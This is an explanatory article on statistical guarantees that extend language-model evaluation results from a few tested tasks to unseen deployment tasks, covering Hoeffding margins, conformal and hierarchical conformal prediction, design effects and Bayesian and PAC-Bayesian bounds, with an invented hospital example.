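# Generalisation guarantees from a few evaluation tasks to unseen deployment tasks

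## What would a guarantee about untested tasks say?

A generalisation guarantee is a mathematical statement that uses a model's results on tested cases to limit how badly the model can do on untested ones. Learning theory, the field that studies such guarantees, began with untested cases of the same kind as the tested ones. For example, if a face classifier is tested on a few thousand photographs, the theory limits its error rate on further photographs from the same source. With language models, the untested cases differ much more from the tested ones. A developer scores a model on a handful of benchmarks, and customers then use it for kinds of work that no benchmark covered. A guarantee for those customers must use results on some kinds of work to limit how badly the model can do on others, which requires an assumption about how they are related.

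In an invented example, a developer tests a model on five suites of 1,000 items each: fixing bugs in Python repositories, answering graduate-level science questions, summarising contracts, handling customer complaints and refusing requests for help with fraud. The model's failure rates are 1%, 2%, 3%, 5% and 9% respectively, an average of 4%. A hospital then wants to use the model to draft discharge letters. What can the developer truthfully tell the hospital about failure rates?

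### Items, tasks and the task environment

An *item* is one question, prompt or episode on which someone scores the model. A *task* is a distribution over items together with a scoring rule. For example, the task "fixing bugs in Python repositories" combines a large pool of possible bugs, some more likely to occur than others, with a rule that scores each attempt by whether the repository's tests pass. An *evaluation suite* is a set of items sampled from one task. A model's *risk* on a task is its expected loss, which ranges from 0 if it never fails to 1 if it always fails. Its failure rate on a suite estimates that risk. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) defines items, tasks and task risk this way.

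How to divide an evaluation into tasks is partly a choice. In an arithmetic example from Wu et al., each sum a + b is its own task with exactly one item, but an evaluator could just as well treat all of addition as one task. The choice matters because the guarantees depend on the number of tasks. Here each of the five suites counts as one task, however many items it holds, so the developer has n = 5 tasks with m = 1,000 items each.

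The *task environment* is the probability distribution from which tasks come. Baxter (2011), in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, develops a theory of what m examples from each of n tasks, all drawn from a distribution Q, reveal about further tasks from Q. For face recognition, Q puts nearly all its weight on problems of recognising particular faces. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, use the same concept to describe the evaluation of language models. But nobody has written down Q for a general-purpose language model. It is an assumption, and most guarantees in this field are only as reliable as that assumption.

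### The item gap and the task gap

Two separate leaps lie between the developer's spreadsheet and the hospital.

The *item gap* is the gap between performance on a task's tested items and performance on the whole task. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, treats this gap in detail. NIST's summary, *New Report*, defines *benchmark accuracy* as performance on the fixed set of questions and *generalized accuracy* as performance on the wider universe of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is more uncertain because the benchmark contains only a selection of those questions, and two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy. A thousand items can still give a fairly precise estimate. If the 1,000 contracts are a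 random sample of contracts, an observed failure rate of 3% puts the true risk at roughly 2% to 4%, with 95% confidence. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) likewise treats a benchmark score as an estimate of expected error only when conditions of this sort hold.

The *task gap* is the gap between the tested tasks and new ones, and adding more items from the tested tasks does not close it. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a toy problem. An agent walks along a row of cells and has to survive five steps to reach its goal. At each step it slips with probability p, which ends the episode. Each value of p is a separate task, and the agent's chance of success is $(1-p)^5$, which is about 90% when p is 0.02 and 59% when p is 0.1. A million episodes at p = 0.02 would measure the 90%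 almost exactly, but they would give no information about how often a new task has p = 0.1. Estimating that requires sampling more values of p.

The developer is in the same position. Growing each suite from 1,000 items to 100,000 would sharpen five numbers and leave n at 5.

### Four claims that sound alike

"The model fails about 4% of the time on new work" could mean several things, some much stronger than others. R(t) denotes the model's risk on task t.

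| Claim | In symbols | What a user can count on |
|---|---|---|
| Average | $\mathbb{E}_{t\sim Q}[R(t)] \le r$ | Across many new tasks, risk averages at most r. A single task can be far worse. |
| Next task | $\Pr[R(t_{\text{new}}) \le u] \ge 1-\alpha$ | Whoever sets limits u by this method, evaluation after evaluation, is right about the next task in a share 1 − α of cases. |
| Most tasks | $\Pr_{t\sim Q}[R(t) \le r] \ge 1-\varepsilon$ | At most a share ε of new tasks exceeds r. Which ones stays open. |
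| Every task | $R(t) \le r$ for all t | The limit holds on any task in the family, including one that an enemy picked. |

Suppose the environment consists of 100 equally likely tasks. The model's risk is 1% on ninety of them, 20% on nine, and 90% on the last. Its average risk is 3.6%. Its risk is at most 1% on 90% of tasks and at most 20% on 99% of tasks. The lowest limit that holds for every task is 90%. All of these figures describe the same model, and its developer could truthfully advertise any of them.

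The average claim suits a buyer who will spread the model over many tasks and cares about the total. It is a weak comfort to the hospital, which has one. Baxter makes the point for his own setting: a good average "does not rule out really bad performance on some tasks". What it does give is a limit on how common such tasks are, by Markov's inequality, since the share of tasks with risk of at least γ cannot exceed the average risk divided by γ. With an average of 3.6%, at most 4% of tasks can have a risk of 90% or more. (The true share in the example is 1%.)

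For a buyer with a single task, a limit on the tail of the risk distribution is more useful. *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (2022) proposes that models for new domains should aim for risk of at most t, with probability at least α over the domains that the environment produces. Setting α to 1 makes this a worst-case goal. The paper's argument for the probabilistic goal is that a guarantee for arbitrary domains is impossible. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), which covers the same work, adds that training for the average can produce models that lack robustness and that training for the worst case tends to be too conservative.

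If someone knew the environment exactly, the next-task claim, "the next task has a risk of at most 20%, with probability 99%", would be equivalent to the most-tasks claim, "99% of tasks have a risk of at most 20%". The claims differ in practice because evaluators have to set the limit from a sample. An evaluator who draws five tasks from the environment above will see only tasks with a 1% risk in 59% of draws ($0.9^5$), and will be tempted to set the limit too low. The next-task claim uses one probability to cover both the luck of the evaluation and the luck of the next task. The most-tasks claim uses separate numbers, with confidence δ for the evaluation and ε for the share of tasks that may break the limit.

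The most-tasks claim is therefore the stronger of the two. With δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.10, it implies that the limit holds for a freshly drawn task with probability at least 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5%. A guarantee for one new task doesn't imply the most-tasks claim. A method could produce limits that hold for every task in nine evaluations out of ten and for no task in the tenth. Its limits would hold for the next task 90% of the time, but everyone who relied on the tenth evaluation would be wrong.

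The claim about every task is much stronger. Five random draws from the example miss the one disastrous task 95% of the time. A statement about probabilities under Q cannot exclude that task either, because it belongs to the environment.

All four concern risk, the long-run failure rate within a task, but some users care about a single outcome. Schnitzer and colleagues contrast a robot that works in a new warehouse for months, where an occasional slip is tolerable, with a medical decision that a doctor makes once. With a guarantee about one future episode on a new task, the evaluator makes poor use of the data, even though the guarantee sounds more modest. Standard bounds for it need independent results, and episodes from the same task are not independent, since they share whatever makes that task easy or hard. The evaluator can therefore use only one episode per task, which would leave five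 of the developer's 5,000 results.

### Where the probability comes from

A *PAC guarantee* ("probably approximately correct") is a bound that holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the evaluation data. If δ = 0.05 and the developer repeated the whole evaluation many times with fresh tasks and items, at most 5% of the repetitions would produce a false bound. This does not mean that this particular model is safe with probability 95%. For claims about the next task, the matching notion is *coverage*, the probability that a stated range or limit contains the result on that task. This probability is over repetitions that each draw a new deployment task as well as a new evaluation.

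Both probabilities require an assumption about how the tasks arise. The standard one is that tasks are *independent and identically distributed*. Tasks are independent if learning which task came first does not change the odds for the second, and identically distributed if they all come from the same environment. A developer who adds a difficult fifth suite because the first four were easy violates independence. A developer who tests on coding tasks and sells to hospitals may well violate the assumption that tasks are identically distributed.

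*Exchangeability* is a weaker assumption than independent and identical draws. The five tested tasks and the deployment task are exchangeable if every order of the six was equally probable from the start. The discharge letters could then just as easily have been one of the tested tasks and the Python bugs the untested one. Independent and identical draws are always exchangeable, but exchangeable draws need not be independent. For example, six tasks drawn at random without replacement from a catalogue of forty are exchangeable but not independent, because each draw removes a task from the catalogue.

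### A fixed model or a procedure that learns

Much of the mathematics that people cite for generalisation to new tasks answers a somewhat different question from the hospital's. Baxter's theory concerns a learner that meets a new task, receives training examples for it, and adapts. What the learner carries over from earlier tasks is a *hypothesis space*, a restricted set of candidate solutions in which to search. Baxter therefore scores the space by the best solution it contains for each new task, averaged over the environment:

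$$\mathrm{er}_Q(\mathcal{H}) = \mathbb{E}_{P\sim Q}\Big[\inf_{h\in\mathcal{H}} \mathrm{er}_P(h)\Big],$$

where $\mathrm{er}_P(h)$ is the risk of solution h on task P. The infimum inside the brackets means that the solution may change from task to task. One of the earlier experiments Baxter describes shows the pattern: he and Bartlett trained a measure of distance between images on 400 Japanese characters, then kept that measure fixed while learning to recognise 2,600 others. The system did see examples of the new characters. A small value of $\mathrm{er}_Q$ is good news about what the learner could reach on a new task with enough data, and says little about its first attempt.

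Evaluation mostly concerns a *fixed model*. Wu and colleagues require that nobody retrains or modifies the model during the evaluation, and Schnitzer and colleagues take the trained policy as given, whatever algorithm produced it. For the developer's model, with frozen weights and one standard prompt, the right quantity is $\mathbb{E}_{t\sim Q}[R(t)]$, or one of the tail claims, with no infimum. This still holds if the user pastes examples into the prompt, as long as the evaluation treats them as part of the item. But if the hospital fine-tunes the model on its own letters, the guarantee has to be about the fine-tuning procedure, and results for the frozen model don't cover that.

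The mathematics is easier for a model that was fixed before anyone looked at the evaluation data. When a learner searches through many candidates, some will look good on the tested tasks by luck, so a bound has to account for the size of the search. A bound for a fixed model doesn't need this correction. Many real cases fall in between. A developer who tries a thousand prompts and ships the one that scores best on the evaluation suite has learned from the evaluation, even if the model's weights are frozen.

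### Two distances, and bounds that carry no information

PAC-Bayesian bounds, a family of PAC guarantees for learners, account for that search with the *KL divergence*, which for two distributions p and q over the same options is $\sum_i p_i \ln(p_i/q_i)$. Suppose the developer gives two prompts equal weights of 0.5 before the evaluation and weights of 0.9 and 0.1 afterwards. The divergence of the new weights from the old is 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2, about 0.37. Moving from equal weights on a thousand prompts to full weight on the best one gives a divergence of ln 1,000, about 6.9. The bound loosens as the data move the weights further from where they started. If the chosen prompt had no weight beforehand, the divergence is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing.

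*Total variation distance* is the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any event, so it runs from 0 to 1. Here it mainly measures *task shift*, a difference between the evaluation and deployment environments. If the evaluation environment is half coding and half correspondence, and the deployment environment is 10% coding and 90% correspondence, the distance is 0.4. When losses lie between 0 and 1, average risk can change by at most the total variation distance, which Wu and colleagues use in one of their proofs. A model that never fails at coding and always fails at correspondence reaches this limit, as its average risk rises from 0.5 to 0.9. If the model's risks are instead 0.02 for coding and 0.10 for correspondence, the average rises only from 0.06 to 0.092. A user who knows the distance but not where the model is weak has to allow for a change of 0.4.

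A bound is *vacuous* if it lies at or above the largest possible risk. Such a bound is true, but it was already known before the evaluation. Schnitzer and colleagues' certificate becomes vacuous when none of the sampled tasks meets the required performance after allowance for noise. In that case ε is 1, so the certificate doesn't rule out failure on every new task. Baxter's main theorem requires, among other things, at least $64/\varepsilon^2$ tasks to bring the learner's true average within ε of its measured one. With five tasks, ε is above 3.5, far more than the largest possible risk of 1. A bound that isn't vacuous can still be useless to a particular buyer, such as a proven limit of 60% for a hospital that can tolerate only 2%.

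### The score and the claim

All four claims are about performance beyond the 5,000 items. Wu and colleagues similarly define a *capability* as a function of the model's results over an entire task family, where the results on each task are the full distribution of scores, including on items nobody ran. Average risk and worst-case risk over the family are both capabilities. A suite score isn't, because it depends on which items the evaluator drew, and two models with identical suite scores can have very different capabilities. In the extreme case, a lookup table containing only the correct answers to the developer's 5,000 items would beat the real model on every suite but fail on any new discharge letter.

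A score is therefore evidence for a capability claim, and the strength of that evidence depends on what connects the tested tasks to the rest of the family. Reynolds (2026) approaches the same problem from the philosophy of induction in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*. High marks on a legal benchmark fit the description "good at legal reasoning", but they fit "good at answering legal questions when the relevant text is supplied" and "good at recognising patterns in questions from familiar sources" equally well. These descriptions imply the same results on every scored item but different results on a request for a memo that needs current case law. More items from the same generator may not separate them, which is another example of the task gap.

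Wu and colleagues assume that the evaluator knows the whole task family in advance, but acknowledge that in practice it may be only partly specified. The developer of the five suites has no list of the tasks in its family. Until someone defines a family that contains both Python bugs and discharge letters, and states the probability of each task, "4% on new tasks" has no definite meaning as an average over that family, so no amount of data could prove or refute it.

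## How much can a few randomly drawn tasks show?

The developer of the five suites cannot say which environment its tasks came from, but suppose it drew them independently from the environment in which customers will use the model. Suppose also that it fixed the model before seeing any results, and that it ran enough items on each task to know the five risks exactly: 1%, 2%, 3%, 5% and 9%. Finally, suppose the hospital's discharge letters are one more draw from the same environment. Real evaluations fall short of all these assumptions, so without other kinds of assumptions their guarantees will be weaker than the ones below.

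### A margin for the average

The five risks average 4%. How far above 4% could the average over the whole environment be? Write $\mu$ for that average, $R_i$ for the risk on the i-th tested task and $\bar R$ for the mean of the n tested risks. Hoeffding's inequality answers the question for independent values between 0 and 1, whatever the shape of the environment. For any $\lambda > 0$, Markov's inequality gives

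$$\Pr[\mu - \bar R \ge t] \;\le\; e^{-\lambda n t}\,\Big(\mathbb{E}\,e^{\lambda(\mu - R)}\Big)^n .$$

Because R lies between 0 and 1, the expectation on the right is at most $e^{\lambda^2/8}$. The choice $\lambda = 4t$ then makes the right-hand side as small as possible, namely $e^{-2nt^2}$. Setting this equal to δ and solving for t gives the margin. With probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\mu \;\le\; \bar R + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

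For five tasks and 95% confidence the margin is 0.55, so the developer can promise an average risk of at most 59%. That isn't vacuous, but it's hard to think of a customer who would find it useful. The number of items per task does not appear in the formula at all. (If the developer had used the five results to choose among prompts, the margin would have to grow further, by a penalty that PAC-Bayesian bounds calculate.)

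A developer can do somewhat better by counting passes. Say it decides in advance that a task passes if the model's risk on it is at most 10%. All five tasks pass. If a share p of the tasks in the environment fail, then n independent draws all pass with probability $(1-p)^n$. Values of p for which this probability is below 5% are hard to reconcile with a clean record, and the largest value that survives is

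$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

For n = 5, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the model's risk exceeds 10% on at most 45% of tasks.

| Tasks (n) | Hoeffding margin, 95% confidence | Limit on the share of failing tasks after a clean record |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.55 | 45% |
| 10 | 0.39 | 26% |
| 59 | 0.16 | 5% |
| 100 | 0.12 | 3% |
| 600 | 0.05 | 0.5% |

The Hoeffding margin shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many tasks. The limit after a clean record shrinks much faster, at roughly 3/n, since −ln 0.05 is close to 3. The difference arises because Hoeffding's inequality allows for the most variable environment possible, in which the model succeeds perfectly on half the tasks and fails completely on the other half, and a clean record is evidence against such an environment. But the faster rate holds only while the record stays clean. One failing task among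 the five would raise the limit from 45% to 66%.

### Why no cleverer method beats 45%

Without further assumptions, no statistical method can improve on the 45% figure after five perfect results. The proof compares two environments that an evaluator has a fair chance of confusing.

Call a method *valid* if, in every environment, its upper limit on the average risk is too low in at most a share δ of evaluations. If a valid method returns a limit u whenever n tasks all show zero risk, then u must be at least $1-\delta^{1/n}$. To see why, suppose u is lower, and choose a number p between u and $1-\delta^{1/n}$. Consider an environment where the model always fails on a share p of tasks and never fails on the rest, so its average risk is p. An evaluator there draws n tasks with zero risk with probability $(1-p)^n$, which is more than δ because p is less than $1-\delta^{1/n}$. Each time this happens,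 the method returns u, which is below the true average risk p. The limit is therefore too low in more than a share δ of evaluations, so the method is not valid.

Suppose a method claims with 95% confidence that a model's average risk is at most 30% whenever the model performs perfectly on five randomly drawn tasks. Suppose also that 40% of the tasks in an environment involve scanned handwriting, which the model cannot read, and that the model is perfect on the rest. Its average risk is then 40%, but five random draws include no handwriting tasks 7.8% of the time ($0.6^5$). The method is therefore wrong in at least 7.8% of evaluations, more than the 5% its confidence level allows.

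Even when the model is perfect, as in environment A, the limit after five clean tasks is still 45%. The evaluator can lower it only by ruling out environments like B on other grounds. If the developer knew that no two tasks in the environment differ in risk by more than five percentage points, measuring one task exactly would give the risk of every other task to within five points. Five clean results cannot show that the tasks are this similar, because B can produce them too.

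### What more items can buy

The argument assumed that the risks were known exactly, as they would be with infinitely many items, so the 45% limit holds for suites of any size. For finite suites, there is a standard formula for how quickly extra items stop helping.

Let ρ be the correlation between the results on two items from the same task. If some tasks are hard and others easy, one failure makes another failure on that task more likely, and ρ is above zero. Let σ² be the variance of a single result. The sum of all nm results contains nm variances and, within each of the n tasks, m(m − 1) covariances of size ρσ². Dividing by (nm)² gives the variance of the overall score:

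$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{\sigma^2}{nm}\,\big[\,1 + (m-1)\rho\,\big].$$

Survey statisticians call the bracketed term 1 + (m − 1)ρ the *design effect*. The nm items are as informative as nm/[1 + (m − 1)ρ] independent items, each from its own freshly drawn task. As m grows, this number approaches a limit of n/ρ.

With five suites and ρ = 0.1, the ceiling is 50 independent items. Ten items per suite are worth 26 independent items, 100 are worth 46, and 1,000 are worth 49.6. Estimating ρ from the developer's own failure rates gives a smaller value, about 0.026, which raises the ceiling to about 190, but that estimate comes from only five numbers. Neither 50 nor 190 can validly replace n in the Hoeffding formula, because the design effect describes the variance for a known ρ, and the evaluator doesn't know ρ. In environment B, ρ equals 1, so five suites are worth five items.

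These corrections can be large in language model evaluations. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as draws from an imagined infinite population and recommends *clustered standard errors*, which allow for related questions. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Clustering by passage raised the standard error of one model's score from 0.44 to 1.34. The square of that ratio is a design effect of about 9, so the 9,622 questions were as informative as roughly 1,000 unrelated ones.

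The correlation varies greatly with the kind of group. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) reports a correlation of about 0.74 for templates in GSM-Symbolic, which makes many variants of each school maths problem from a template, and 0.037 for repositories in SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 software problems from 12 Python repositories. A score from 100 maths problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 when they came from ten. Templates and repositories are both groups within what this report counts as a single task. Neither Miller nor Qiu measured the correlation for whole tasks as different as fixing code and writing discharge letters.

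An evaluator could not detect the problem from the usual error bars. In Qiu's maths experiment, the ordinary 95% interval stayed about 13.5 points wide as the problems came from fewer templates, while its coverage fell from 99% to 51%. Resampling whole groups from the data, a common remedy, gave 85% coverage with ten templates. On SWE-bench it gave 53% with two repositories and 0% with one, since a single repository contains no information about differences between repositories. Estimating ρ from other data did work. For SWE-bench, Qiu used the published results of ten earlier systems to widen the interval for new ones, which brought coverage to about 95%. The same approach could work for tasks, provided that earlier models had run on many of them and that the new model's strengths vary across tasks about as much as theirs did. The second condition may not hold, since ρ ranged from 0.007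 to 0.073 even among the SWE-bench systems.

One exception is an environment that consists of a short, finite list of tasks. If the evaluator draws from the list without replacement, the uncertainty falls as the tested tasks cover more of it. Qiu's formula multiplies the between-group variance by one minus the share of groups drawn. When 40 SWE-bench problems came from eight of the ten repositories that were large enough, the score varied slightly less than with 40 problems drawn at random. For a developer who tests five of forty tasks, the factor is 0.875, which reduces the variance only a little.

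Running the same items again helps even less than adding items. Zhang, Cai and Chen (2025), in *Beyond the Singular*, split the variance of a benchmark score into a part due to the model's randomness on each prompt and a part due to differences between prompts. Repetition averages away the first part but does not reduce the second. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, estimated both parts by running 16 models five times each on 99 programming problems. About 80% of the problems ended in five passes or five failures. Unlimited repetition would have narrowed the typical model's confidence interval by only 14%.

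### A limit for the next task

The 45% figure applies to the environment as a whole. The hospital has only one task, so the developer can use a different argument, called *conformal prediction*, which assumes only exchangeability. If the five tested tasks and the discharge letters are exchangeable, the letters are equally likely to have any rank in risk among the six. The chance that they have the highest risk is therefore at most one in six. The highest risk among the five tested tasks is 9%, so the developer can state a limit of 9% for the next task with coverage of at least 5/6, or 83%.

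This statement is much more attractive than any the Hoeffding margin gave, but five tasks cannot support it at higher coverage. With n tested tasks, the next task is the worst of all n + 1 with probability up to 1/(n + 1), which drops to 5% at n = 19. With fewer than 19 tasks, the only upper limit on risk that guarantees 95% coverage in every environment is 100%.

The hospital may instead want to know about a single letter. Standard methods for this can use only one result per task. Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas (2018) studied several ways around this limit in *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models*. In *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, Lee, Barber and Willett (2023) developed *hierarchical conformal prediction* (HCP), which uses every result. For a fixed model, HCP works as follows.

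1. Give every tested item a score that is higher for worse results. Here the score is the item's loss.
2. Give each of the n tasks a weight of 1/(n + 1), and divide it equally among the task's items, so that a large suite counts no more than a small one.
3. Put the remaining weight of 1/(n + 1) on an infinitely bad score. It stands in for the new task, whose results nobody has seen.
4. Add up the weights from the best score to the worst until they reach 1 − α. The score at that point is the limit T.

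If $F_k(t)$ is the share of items in task k with a score of at most t, the limit is

$$T = \min\Big\{\,t:\ \frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{k=1}^{n}F_k(t)\ \ge\ 1-\alpha\Big\},$$

and T is infinite if no t qualifies. (When Lee and colleagues use the method for forecasting, they first set some groups aside to fit the forecasting model. A model and loss that were fixed in advance don't require this.)

The HCP theorem states that one new item from a new task has a score of at most T with probability at least 1 − α. It requires *hierarchical exchangeability*, which means that the tasks are exchangeable with one another and the items are exchangeable within each task. Under this assumption, the new item is like a random item from a random one of the n + 1 tasks. If the evaluator could also see the new task's items, the new item's score would therefore fall within the lowest 1 − α of the total weight with probability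 at least 1 − α. The evaluator cannot see those items, so HCP gives them all infinite scores, which may raise T but never lowers it.

The developer's 5,000 items include 200 failures, and each item has a weight of 1/6,000, so the 4,800 passes add up to exactly 0.8. At 80% coverage, the limit T is therefore zero, and the developer can predict that the next letter will pass. One more failure would have raised T to 1, which rules out neither a pass nor a failure. The finite weights add up to 5/6, so any coverage above 5/6, or about 83%, also gives an uninformative limit. The 80% is a long-run rate over evaluations and letters together. It includes evaluations with more than 200 failures, where the limit is 1 and cannot be wrong, so it does not mean that at most 20% of this hospital's letters will fail.

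One of Dunn and colleagues' methods leaves out the weight at infinity. It averages the tested tasks' distributions and takes the quantile directly. Dunn and colleagues proved that its coverage approaches the target as the number of tasks grows without limit. Lee and colleagues derived its guarantee for a finite number of tasks, which is 79% coverage with five tasks and a target of 95%. In their simulations with only ten calibration groups and a target of 80%, the averaging method fell short at 76.6%, while HCP, which keeps the weight at infinity, overshot at 85.5%.

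Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction*, extended HCP to users who already have a few results from the new task. Their procedure picks one tested task at random, removes it from the data and assigns its number of items to the new task. It uses half of the early results to adapt the scores to the new task, and it moves some of the weight at infinity onto the other half. The method suits data with many tested tasks. If the hospital had tried ten letters, the developer's four remaining suites of 1,000 items would support coverage of at most 80%, less than plain HCP. The hospital would do better to set the suites aside and test 19 of its own letters, though discharge letters would then no longer be an untested task. If those letters are exchangeable with the next one and all 19 pass, ordinary conformal prediction gives 95% coverage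 for a pass on the next.

### Nineteen tasks or fifty-nine

Nineteen randomly drawn tasks are enough to claim, with 95% coverage, that the next task will pass. The stronger claim that at least 95% of all tasks pass takes 59 tasks at 95% confidence, because the extra forty are needed to guard against an unlucky draw of evaluation tasks.

Suppose many evaluators each draw 19 tasks and use the highest observed risk as their limit. An evaluator's limit is too low for more than 5% of tasks whenever all 19 draws miss the worst 5% of the environment, which can happen with probability $0.95^{19}$, or 38%. Other evaluators' limits cover nearly all tasks, and the average coverage is 95%. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives a theorem that the true coverage of a limit, given the data behind it, is at least as good as a draw from a Beta distribution with parameters (1 − α)(n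 + 1) and α(n + 1). For 19 tasks and α = 0.05, these parameters are 19 and 1. The mean of this distribution is 95%, but a coverage of 90% or lower is quite possible.

Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, showed how to limit the probability of an unlucky evaluation. The probability of drawing n tasks that all miss the worst 5% must be at most 5%, and the smallest n with $0.95^n \le 0.05$ is 59. Vovk also gives a simpler formula based on Hoeffding's inequality, with the same margin as in the table above, and calls it "somewhat crude". That formula requires about 600 tasks.

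Both kinds of statement apply to the developer's limit of 9%. It holds for the next task with probability at least 83%. With 95% confidence, it also holds for at least 55% of the tasks in the environment, which is 100% minus the clean-record limit of 45%. A regulator who reviews hundreds of evaluations and uses each one for a single task can rely on the first statement, and should find that the limits hold in about 83% of cases or more. A hospital group that relies on this one evaluation to use the model for a hundred different tasks should use the second statement, because an unlucky draw of five tasks would affect all hundred decisions.

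### Why published error bars look so much better

Evaluators rarely publish intervals as wide as these. The usual 95% interval is the average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which the central limit theorem justifies when there are many independent observations. For the developer's five risks, it is 4% plus or minus 2.8 points, so the average risk over new tasks appears to be at most 7%.

In the earlier environment of 100 tasks, the average risk is 3.6%, but in 59% of evaluations all five sampled tasks have a measured risk of exactly 1%. The standard error is then zero, and the confidence interval runs from 1% to 1%. This nominal 95% interval therefore misses the true average in at least 59% of evaluations.

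Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, documented the same failure for items. They simulated 80,000 evaluations with between 3 and 100 items and counted how often each kind of interval contained the model's true accuracy. With 100 items, the nominal 95% CLT interval contained it 92.5% of the time, and coverage was lower with fewer items. This interval has zero width if a model gets every item right, and it can extend beyond 100% if the score is close to perfect. Bootstrap intervals, which resample the observed items, also contained the true accuracy too rarely. Wilson's interval, which is designed for proportions, and simple Bayesian intervals did well.

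Bowyer and colleagues simulated items in groups and found that neither the ordinary normal interval nor Miller's clustered version had the right coverage in small samples. This is consistent with Miller's formulas, which assume a large number of independent draws. When items are grouped, the number of groups has to be large, and five suites provide only five groups.

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, also warns against bootstrap intervals, based on simulations with fewer than 100 items, and finds that a Bayesian method from Bowyer and colleagues for comparing two models deteriorates above about 125 items. Arawjo's software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 cases. If each case is a task, a developer with only a few tasks would get no statistics, which is arguably the right output.

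### Bayesian models and the prior on task variation

In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations with groups, one method, a *Bayesian hierarchical model*, had the right coverage at every sample size. Such a model describes the evaluation in layers. The environment has an average risk μ, each task draws its own risk from a Beta distribution centred on μ, and each item fails with probability equal to its task's risk. A second parameter, d, sets how tightly the tasks' risks cluster around μ. The evaluator states in advance how plausible different values of μ and d are (the *prior*), and Bayes' rule combines this with the results. In practice, a computer draws many pairs of μ and d from the prior and weights each pair by how well it predicts the observed numbers of failures.

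This approach improves on the methods above by using every item, coping with suites of unequal size, and giving a direct probability for statements such as "the risk on the next task is below 10%". It can also give much lower limits than 45%. These lower limits come from the prior, and with five tasks they depend mostly on the prior for variation between tasks.

Suppose five suites of 1,000 items produce no failures, the best possible result, and the prior on the average risk is uniform. In this model the correlation within tasks is ρ = 1/(d + 1), so choosing d also sets ρ. For different fixed values of ρ, the table gives the upper limit that the average risk falls below with 95% probability.

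| Assumed correlation within tasks (ρ) | 95% limit on average risk after 5,000 passes |
|---|---|
| 0 (all tasks equally hard) | 0.06% |
| 0.1 | 1.4% |
| 0.5 | 8% |
| 0.9 | 28% |
| 1 (each task all or nothing) | 39% |

The data are the same in every row, but the limits differ by a factor of more than 600. The evaluation counts as 5,000 independent passes at ρ = 0 but as only five at ρ = 1, where the uniform prior adds the equivalent of a sixth and so lowers the limit from 45% to 39%. An evaluator who doesn't want to fix ρ can put a prior on it too. Bowyer and colleagues' prior for d gives even odds that ρ is above or below about 0.6, which leads to a limit of roughly 24%. Someone who expected tasks to be much alike would get a limit close to those in the table's top rows, and the 5,000 passes would do little to show which prior was right.

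Results with some failures contain more information about how risk varies between tasks, but five tasks still don't contain much. The developer's risks have a standard deviation of 3.2 points. Even if risks in the environment followed a normal distribution, a 95% interval for the true standard deviation would run from 1.9 to 9.1 points. The shape of the distribution is a further assumption. A Beta distribution cannot describe an environment with one cluster of tasks near 1% and another near 20%. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) proposes mixtures of Beta distributions, which can have several clusters, for evaluations with small budgets. But if all five tested tasks come from the low-risk cluster, a mixture can at most allow for the possibility of a high-risk one, and the prior again determines how large that cluster might be.

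This is consistent with the proof about the two environments. In that proof, a valid method keeps its error rate in every environment, including B. A Bayesian method keeps it on average over environments drawn from its prior, so it can still do so while being wrong in B if the prior makes B very improbable. An evaluator who assumed ρ = 0.1 in an environment like B would wrongly report a limit of 1.4% after every clean evaluation.

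This also affects how to read the simulations that favour the model. Bowyer and colleagues generated their grouped data from the same priors that their Bayesian method then used, so good coverage was close to guaranteed. They also tested cases where models performed better or worse than expected under the uniform prior, and found that the Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than the normal ones. That is reassuring about the prior on average performance, but with five suites the prior on variation between tasks matters more. The best way to defend that prior would be to take it from earlier models' results, as Qiu did for repositories. Those models must have been run on many tasks from the same environment, so someone would still have to draw the tasks that the developer hoped to do without.

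## How do PAC-Bayesian meta-learning bounds work?

The margins for randomly drawn tasks hold only if the developer fixed the model before seeing any results. Suppose the developer tried 1,000 prompts on the five suites and shipped the one with the best average, and that each prompt fails completely on its own random 60% of the tasks in the environment and never fails on the rest. About ten of the prompts would pass all five suites by luck (1,000 × $0.4^5$). The Hoeffding margin would then give a 95% upper limit of 55% on the winner's average risk, which is really 60%. This limit would be false in almost every repetition of the evaluation.

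PAC-Bayesian bounds correct for this kind of luck. Researchers first developed them for learning a single task and later extended them to meta-learning, where a learner uses several tasks to prepare for new ones.

### One task and many candidates

For example, a developer might test a set of candidates on a single task, summarising contracts, with m = 1,000 items. The candidates may be prompts, settings of the model's weights, or *checkpoints* (copies of the model saved at different points in training). Before seeing any results, the developer chooses a probability distribution over the candidates, called the *prior*, π. After seeing the results, the developer chooses another distribution, the *posterior*, ρ, by any method. The deployed system draws a candidate from ρ each time someone uses it, so its risk R(ρ) is the average of the candidates' risks, weighted by ρ. Its average loss on the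 tested items is $\hat R(\rho)$.

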